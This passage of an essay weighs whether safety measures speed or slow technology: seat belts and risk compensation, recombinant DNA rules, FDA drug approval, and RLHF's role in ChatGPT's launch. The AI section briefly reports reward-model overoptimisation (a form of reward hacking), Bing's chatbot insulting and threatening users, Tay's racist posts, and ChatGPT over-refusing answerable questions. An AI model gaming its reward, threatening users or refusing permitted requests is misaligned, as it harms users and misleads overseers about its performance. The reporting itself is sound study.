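With the better method, seat belts clearly save people in cars, and deaths among people outside cars show no significant change. A smaller set of accident data, from 17 states over six years, also showed no significant effect. The top row appears to strongly support Peltzman, but it uses the weaker method, which Cohen and Einav think is why some earlier studies found careless driving.

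A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out some effect. At the unfavourable end of the 95% range, a 10% rise in belt use would increase deaths outside cars by about 2%. With roughly 5,000 such deaths a year and 35,000 inside cars, that would mean about 100 more deaths outside cars and about 465 fewer inside, so even on this pessimistic reading the added deaths would be about a fifth of those prevented.

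A shortfall in the number of lives saved is harder to explain. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4 to 8% of all traffic deaths. The federal government's estimate was 5,536, about 14%. Cohen and Einav attribute the difference to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. But the saving would also fall short of the engineering estimate if belted drivers took more risks and mostly killed themselves or their passengers, and deaths outside cars might then hardly change. The flat accident counts are evidence against this, though police records miss many minor crashes.

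Cohen and Einav also reported a result they could not explain. In one version of their analysis, deaths among people outside cars were almost 9% higher under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement). The increase disappeared when they changed the form of the equation.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data extended to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to primary enforcement, and with newer methods that better handle effects that vary between states and over time. Primary laws reduced the death rate in cars by 5 to 9%. Laws that let police issue a fine only after stopping a driver for something else had weaker and less certain effects. The main results show no rise in deaths outside cars, but when the analysis gave more weight to populous states, three of four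 versions showed a rise after states moved to primary enforcement. The evidence that belt laws save lives is therefore robust, but a modest amount of compensation remains possible.

*Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* cites the US Department of Transportation's estimate that seat belts cut an individual's risk of death in a crash by 45%. It also cites later research that put the reduction in injuries, fatal and non-fatal, at 60% in front seats and 44% in rear seats.

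### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and Ohio

Anti-lock brakes are an almost literal test of the comparison between safety measures and brakes. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during an emergency stop. Unlike with seat belts, a driver can feel them working without crashing.

In the best-known trial, managers of a Munich taxi fleet randomly assigned drivers to cars with or without the new brakes. Otherwise, cautious drivers might have chosen the safer cars. The researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, were testing a prediction of Gerald Wilde's homeostasis theory, that drivers would cancel out the brakes' safety benefit. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, reports that they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

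The fleet had 747 accidents over the three years, according to Wilde's later account. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Their drivers caused somewhat fewer of their accidents but were involved in more that were not their fault. Sensors in twenty taxis recorded more hard braking in the cars with anti-lock brakes. Observers posed as passengers on 113 trips without knowing which brakes each taxi had. They saw drivers with anti-lock brakes turn more sharply, keep to their lanes less accurately and get into more conflicts with other traffic. But these drivers were faster at only one of the four points where the researchers measured speed. They seem to have used up the safety gain without driving much faster.

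Wilde had a theory to defend, and taxi drivers are unusual because they drive all day and learn exactly what their brakes can do. American government researchers looked for the same behaviour among ordinary motorists and mostly failed to find it. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent cars to twelve Ohio commuters for two months, with the anti-lock brakes working for one month and switched off for the other. They told the commuters the study was testing sensors. The anti-lock brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance or lane changes. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect. A larger roadside study found that cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at each site, but the difference could have been due to chance.

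Two other findings help explain why the Ohio and Munich results differed. In an earlier test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which was not part of the government's research, drivers who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised hard stops did drive faster. In the government's national telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had the system, so they could hardly have adapted their driving to it.

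The crash records for cars with antilock brakes were disappointing at first. Mazzae and colleagues recount that an early study found 24% fewer fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. By 2000, a study with more recent crash data had found benefits in most types of crash. Researchers never established that faster driving had caused the early increase in fatal run-off-road crashes.

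Compensation also seems to depend on the driver. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study from 2023, linked three safety systems to more speeding tickets, but only for cars that had also received parking tickets. The study can't establish that the systems caused the speeding. Racing drivers are an extreme case because they are paid to use any extra safety to race harder. A 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased.

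### Did safer cars mean more driving?

Seat belts could not have created mass motoring, because it came before them. They might still have sped up its later growth if fear of dying in a crash had been holding people back. The death rates below from 1966 onwards are Keller's. The other figures come from federal statistics or are calculated from them.

| United States | 1950 | 1966 | 1980 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
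| Miles driven (billions) | 458 | 926 | 1,527 | 3,095 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 7.2 | 5.50 | 3.34 | 1.12 |
| Deaths | 33,000 | 51,000 | 51,000 | 35,000 |

Driving grew by about 4.5% a year between 1950 and 1966, when few cars had seat belts and more people died per mile driven than in later years. Growth slowed to 3.6% a year from 1966 to 1980 and to 2% a year after that. Oil prices and a maturing market help to explain the slowdown, so it isn't evidence that safety rules held driving back. But there is also no sign in the figures that a lack of belts had been limiting it. Incomes, fuel prices, new highways and the growth of suburbs are much more plausible causes of the rise in mileage.

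The number of road deaths was almost exactly the same in 1980 as in 1966, though Keller writes that it had fallen considerably. The death rate per mile fell by 39%, but mileage rose by 65%. By 2015 the rate was a fifth of its 1966 level and people drove more than three times as far, which offset about 60% of the safety gain. The equivalent share for American airlines after 1960 was about 8%. Unlike Peltzman's offset, this one comes from extra miles, which people had many reasons to drive, and would have occurred even if every driver had been as careful as before.

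Belts and regulation also explain only part of the fall in the death rate, which had already come down between 1950 and 1966. Keller quotes one estimate of 613,000 lives saved and another of 3.5 million. Assuming that the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level for half a century without regulation gives roughly the larger number. That assumption credits regulation with the effects of every improvement in roads, emergency medicine and policing.

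### The seat belt in AI debates

The software company Salesforce tells businesses planning to use AI that the car industry offers them a lesson, "safety sells". But by its own account, buyers at first found seat belts uncomfortable and restrictive, and public expectations changed because of federal laws requiring belts in cars and state laws requiring people to wear them. If that is right, legislators created the demand that Salesforce wants companies to profit from. Volvo's experience fits the slogan better than Detroit's does, and a company that sells safety to willing buyers may well gain from it. Even so, higher sales at one firm would not show that safety measures made the whole industry move faster.

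The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* uses the example more carefully, without claiming that seat belts sped cars up. It addresses supporters of technology who are inclined to dismiss talk of AI risk, and argues that inventing seat belts was part of progress in cars, just as designing safety mechanisms will be part of progress in AI. It also concedes that technology used to come first and safety later, and that people had to die before anyone added the protection.

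Critics of rapid AI development build on that concession, arguing that manufacturers widely fitted belts only after cars had been on the road for decades, and that AI developers should avoid this pattern. Some defenders of fast progress accept the history but conclude that society should have developed safety technology sooner instead of slowing cars down. The two sides disagree about what to do when the safety technology isn't ready, and the history of belts can't settle that because nobody delayed cars until belts were ready.

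Third Bit also argues that technology companies that say regulation will destroy innovation are repeating what carmakers said, and that the carmakers were wrong. The history supports this, since the car industry survived and driving kept growing. But this is a much weaker claim than that seat belts let the industry move faster, and the carmakers' mistake doesn't prove that technology companies are wrong now.

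A quarter of a century passed between Volvo's three-point belt and the first American law that made anyone wear one, and Americans drove more almost every year in between. Many people died because of the delay. Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. If that held over a wider range than they studied, raising use from 15%, about New York's level before its law, to 70% nationwide would have saved around 7,500 people a year.

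## Genetic research rules and drug approval since 1962

Cars were on the road before they had seat belts, but in 1974 biologists stopped a new kind of experiment before it had hurt anyone. They resumed it seven months later under safety rules. American drug companies also need government approval before they can sell a new medicine. The need for permission can limit how soon researchers run an experiment and how soon a new drug reaches patients.

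### From the moratorium to the guidelines

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

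By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier method, using an enzyme that cut DNA so that its ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), scientists universally observed it.

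In February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Of these, 21 were journalists and most of the rest came from research institutions, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of technical argument, then an evening when lawyers warned the scientists about liability and government control. The next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium.

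The statement matched precautions to estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be much more dangerous than the originals | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
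| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure indoors, and bacteria that survive poorly outside |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria confined to the laboratory by rigorous testing |

Scientists were still to put off some work altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

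Weakened bacteria were the part of this scheme most likely to speed up research. According to the Asilomar statement, better biological barriers would let researchers relax the physical ones, so a safer bacterium could let them do an experiment in an ordinary laboratory instead of a scarce, expensive one. The rules that followed required that, in one class of these bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory.

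The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, adopted the conference statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that it issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental review because scientists were losing their commitment to the voluntary agreement and opponents in several towns were threatening to seek local bans.

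### How the rules loosened

According to Fredrickson, the guidelines needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. He blames the lack of a procedure for changing them, slow government clearance and pressure from opponents. The scientists who wrote the rules had also consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, would start an epidemic. In 1977 members of Congress introduced the first of 12 bills to regulate the research, and an environmental group sued to stop it. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

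The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later steps. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the physical precautions for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the rules. Two leading biologists proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

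The race to make human insulin shows that the rules could slow research. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because copying the human insulin gene required the highest level of containment. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material. That September, Genentech, a young California company, had bacteria making human insulin. It had used DNA built from chemicals, which was less restricted under the guidelines than DNA taken from human cells. The chemistry and the lighter rules probably both contributed to its success.

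American regulators approved the insulin in October 1982, seven and a half years after Asilomar. Berg and Singer acknowledge that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, which they attribute to the difficulty of the experiments.

### Did the rules buy public permission?

Berg and Singer, who helped organise the Asilomar conference, think scientists benefited from speaking openly. The United States avoided restrictive legislation, and officials adopted strict rules that they could relax as knowledge improved. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated.

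That safety record is good evidence that the experiments were safe, but much weaker evidence that the rules made them safe. Berg and Singer themselves believe that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right. If so, the precautions removed almost no hazard, and they helped research move faster by persuading the public and Congress to let it continue.

The threatened local bans support this view, as do events in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A review board of residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes the city's hearing as shaping the modern biotechnology industry. Cambridge later became one of the industry's main centres, although its universities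 would probably have attracted companies anyway.

The organisers' own warning had helped to cause the alarm. Fredrickson wrote that scientists' voluntary restrictions had jeopardised the freedom their work depended on. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant, at the height of the dispute, to say whether he regretted speaking out. The guidelines may therefore have lifted a political limit that the proposal for a moratorium had strengthened. But biologists had discussed the danger at open meetings since 1973, and the public might have trusted them less if it had learned of the danger from someone else.

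### Who decided what the question was

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that social interests, including those of governments, companies and scientists, settled the dispute while the technical problems remained unresolved. She drew on interviews and many archives, and compared the United States with Britain, where trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the advisory committee. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, then moved back towards it as governments began to worry about international competition.

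Wright also questioned the main scientific evidence for loosening the rules. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and the chairman reported in a widely circulated letter that they agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen. Wright argued that this left other hazards unsettled, such as harm to an individual who carried the altered bacteria.

New evidence and commercial pressure arrived in the same years, so the timing of the changes does not show how much each contributed. Laboratory findings alone do not easily explain why British and American policy converged, but the 17–3 vote to keep the American rules mandatory shows that people who wanted fewer controls did not always win.

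The Asilomar agenda was narrow. Berg and Singer say the meeting deliberately excluded broader ethical questions because there was too little time and the applications were still speculative. The activist group Science for the People sent a letter asking the meeting to prolong the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. The law professor Alexander Capron, who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do ...".

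Some of them also had a financial interest in the answer, or soon would. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early experiment with animal DNA heightened safety concerns and encouraged entrepreneurs. These financial interests are a good reason to involve other people in deciding how fast to go, though they don't make the scientists' estimates of risk wrong.

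Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, contradicts the organisers' account by arguing that self-regulation eventually produced distrust, though he accepts that it can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run. He bases this argument on how scientists have since held up Asilomar as a model, and the same objection applies to AI companies that write their own rules. His claim is difficult to test because later disputes over modified crops, patents and corporate power also affected trust in genetics. In Cambridge, residents questioned the experts and still let the work go ahead, which is limited evidence that research can continue when outsiders are involved.

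The argument remained unsettled after the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, which also credits the original meeting and genetic engineering for today's insulin. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the new agenda included biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. It also reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, distinguishes three accounts of the 1975 meeting: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption and an elite gathering that shut others out.

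The later meeting was broader, but attendance was still by invitation. Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, attended as one of the "Next Generation Leaders" and wrote a critical account. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats both conferences as public performances of responsibility and finds similarities in how the scientists at each related to their audience.

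### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962 an American drug company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began holding up an application for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children, mostly in Europe. The scandal persuaded Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, although the old law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market.

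The new law required a drug's maker to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked before selling it, much as aircraft makers had to provide evidence for certification. A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected, and it needed the agency's clearance before testing the drug on people.

Two years before his study of car safety, Sam Peltzman examined the effects of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have been introduced without the law. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed essentially the whole fall to the law. He estimated that its net cost to patients was equal to a 5 to 10%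 tax on their drug purchases.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already fallen by about half between its 1959 peak and 1962. Introductions also declined in other countries. Henry Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not tighten its rules in the same way, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That leaves a twofold decline attributable to the American law, which is still large but smaller than the effect Peltzman estimated.

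### Confidence as part of the product

In *Reputation and Power* (2010) and related papers, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter answers Peltzman by arguing that approval helps create the market for new drugs as well as restricting it. Patients can rarely tell whether a pill cured them or they would have recovered anyway, and doctors see too few cases to be sure. Approval gives both enough confidence to use new drugs, which gives companies a reason to develop good ones.

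An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that 4 in 10 drugs are effective, and that a patient would pay $100 for an effective drug and nothing for a useless one. A patient who cannot tell which drugs are effective will pay no more than $40. If an effective drug costs $60 per patient to develop and make, its maker loses money and leaves the market, leaving only sellers of useless drugs. A law requiring trials that cost another $20 per patient would raise the maker's cost to $80, but patients who trusted the approval would pay up to $100, so the maker could sell the drug at a profit.

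If 9 in 10 drugs worked, a patient would pay $90 without any approval, and the same law would add $20 to the cost of a market that already functioned. Carpenter and Peltzman therefore disagree partly about how many useless drugs doctors were prescribing before 1962. Peltzman concluded from the sales of new drugs over time that the waste had been small. But by 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of them, or about 31%, ineffective. The FDA counted products rather than sales, so a few popular and effective drugs could still have made up most of what patients took.

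Carpenter's evidence is mainly historical. It shows that doctors, investors and foreign regulators came to rely on the FDA's judgement, but nobody has compared the American drug market with an identical one that did not require approval. The law could have increased confidence in each drug while also reducing the number of drugs.

### What deadlines did to approval

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients with AIDS were pressing the FDA to decide faster. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aimed to decide most applications within fixed deadlines, initially 12 months for ordinary drugs and later 6 months for priority ones. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.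 A shortage of reviewers had been slowing approvals, and hiring more reviewers sped them up without changing the standard of evidence.

The deadlines themselves may have had a cost. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months with drugs approved at other times:

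| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given the most serious type of warning label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form of the drug discontinued by its maker | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. The range around that estimate is very wide, from under 3% to 36%, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

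FDA analysts replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the differences were no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern remained. A larger study by Carpenter and others in 2012 again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. Reviewers may also take longest over drugs with troubling data, so some of the difference could come from the drugs themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

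Faster approval can still prevent more deaths than it causes. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years, which is 18 to 40% of the estimated gain.

### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

People who argue that safety measures let technology move faster often cite the death of Jesse Gelsinger, which supposedly set gene therapy back by a decade or more. Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

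The FDA found that University of Pennsylvania researchers had treated Jesse Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. It suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. The NIH then learned that researchers using similar viruses elsewhere had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

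Oversight had been loosening before Gelsinger died. In 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the advisory committee that dated from the Asilomar period and leaving approval of human gene transfer to the FDA. The committee survived but lost its power to approve trials. That change alone cannot explain the death, because the committee had approved the Pennsylvania trial in 1995.

The number of new trials worldwide fell only modestly. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database lists roughly 70 that began in 1998, 115 in 1999 and 95 in 2000. The 2000 total was about a sixth below the 1999 record but higher than in any year before 1999. The number recovered to nearly 110 in 2001, fell to about 85 in 2003, and was back above 110 by 2005. The 2003 low followed a different accident, in which children in a French trial developed leukaemia after gene therapy for an immune disorder. The FDA suspended 27 American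 trials in response.

These counts could understate the damage. Before Gelsinger died, researchers had already planned many of the trials that began in 2000, and a count of new trials does not measure how ambitious they were. Investment is an even poorer guide, because biotechnology shares in general collapsed after March 2000.

A more basic problem was that gene therapy rarely worked. In 1995 an NIH panel reported that no trial had yet definitively shown a benefit to patients, although the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017. Researchers would have needed better ways to deliver genes during those years even if Gelsinger had lived.

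His death did affect which methods they pursued. James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania institute that ran the trial, turned increasingly to a different family of viruses that provoked weaker immune reactions. His laboratory discovered the member of that family that delivers the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants that the FDA approved in 2019.

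## Alignment training and the launch of chatbots since 2019

Unlike airliners and new drugs, chatbots did not need a regulator's approval in 2022. Safety research could therefore bring them to market sooner only by making them more useful or by making companies more willing to release them. It probably did both through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that came largely from researchers who wanted to learn how to control far more capable AI. In this section, "pace" means how soon companies put chatbots into use and how fast they then developed stronger models.

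### How the training works

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. Researchers asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, because a list of writing exercises was a plausible continuation of the prompt.

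In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues used people's comparisons to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. An OpenAI team applied the method to language models in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps that turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

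1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training process adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

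The reward model gives each answer a score r. It estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that a person will prefer it, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95%. Once the model predicts people's choices well, it can score far more answers than people could read.

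The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for too long will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model moved too far from its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human preference comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. The reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement was false.

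### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Researchers feared that alignment training would make models less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues warned that if a technique's alignment tax was high, developers might use unaligned models instead.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made some of the first measurements of how alignment affects a model's performance, before Anthropic had applied RLHF. They put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant in front of each request. On two tests of writing Python code, this lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of predicting a missing word, it slightly lowered scores at every size. They cautioned that more intensive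 methods might reduce performance more.

OpenAI found that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That model's final training stage used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

Alignment training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction task into the last stage of training, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on several tests.

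In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF severely reduced the performance of small models but improved that of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most tests given without worked examples. It also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. They concluded that aligned models were likely to be more "deployable" and that there was little reason to release unaligned ones.

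These experiments show the gain in usefulness more clearly than the gain in safety. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's because it was also better at following harmful instructions.

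Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two goals often conflict. A reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Language models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both. The same technique could therefore make a chatbot both more attractive to customers and more dangerous if the company used only the helpfulness comparisons.

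### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. It said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs, but acknowledged that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

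The model underlying ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history published in March 2023, OpenAI's John Schulman said ChatGPT's raw capabilities barely differed from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. A lack of raw capability therefore did not keep a popular chatbot off the market during most of 2022.

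ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasted it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still mention AI only briefly in their back pages. He concluded that practical alignment work is "accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments.

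### Christiano and his critics

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to test harder ideas for supervising advanced AI, most of which needed a working method for training models on human judgements. He argued that RLHF's commercial effect was small because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also argued that slowing progress by keeping models unhelpful might backfire, because people would underestimate what the models could do and progress would come more abruptly when they found out.

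He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had sped up AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano objected at first, but Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

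Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of human-level AI. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16, partly because he thought the new money would go to the companies trying hardest to build such systems. Both estimates were guesses, and both covered the whole product, not just RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply that RLHF brought human-level AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

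Christiano was judging his own work, and his argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway also reduces the credit he can claim for its benefits. He answered that most research gets something done sooner than it otherwise would be, and that an earlier start gave safety researchers more time for the next problem. But it also gave companies more time to build more capable models.

### What was holding chatbots back

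The closest thing to a direct test of RLHF's commercial value is a comparison of two OpenAI models available to developers. The older one, text-davinci-002, had learned from written demonstrations and highly rated samples, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported the newer model's release in the same week as ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the improvement may not be due to RLHF alone. Average quality also matters less to a company than how rarely its chatbot embarrasses it.

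Bad behaviour had stopped other products. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta took its Galactica model offline after it generated false research. OpenAI's staff saw the ChatGPT launch as risky and discussed waiting for the more capable GPT-4 or releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding.

Other limits had nothing to do with training. ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it by typing into a box, whereas earlier models mainly served programmers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had expected another company to build a chatbot on the model during the roughly ten months it was available. But for a long time OpenAI's own rules had barred developers from most interesting uses of chatbots. OpenAI could lift that restriction whenever it felt confident enough, and RLHF probably contributed to that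 confidence.

Once the race to release chatbots had started, Microsoft tolerated a good deal of bad behaviour from its own. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, though he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and gradually relaxed the limit, but it kept the service running, whereas it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016.

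Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but in December 2022 its executives told staff that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA. The model is unlikely to have become much safer in two months, but Google now had a popular competitor in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety work thus appears to have led Google to move faster, even though Google had not made the same safety gain.

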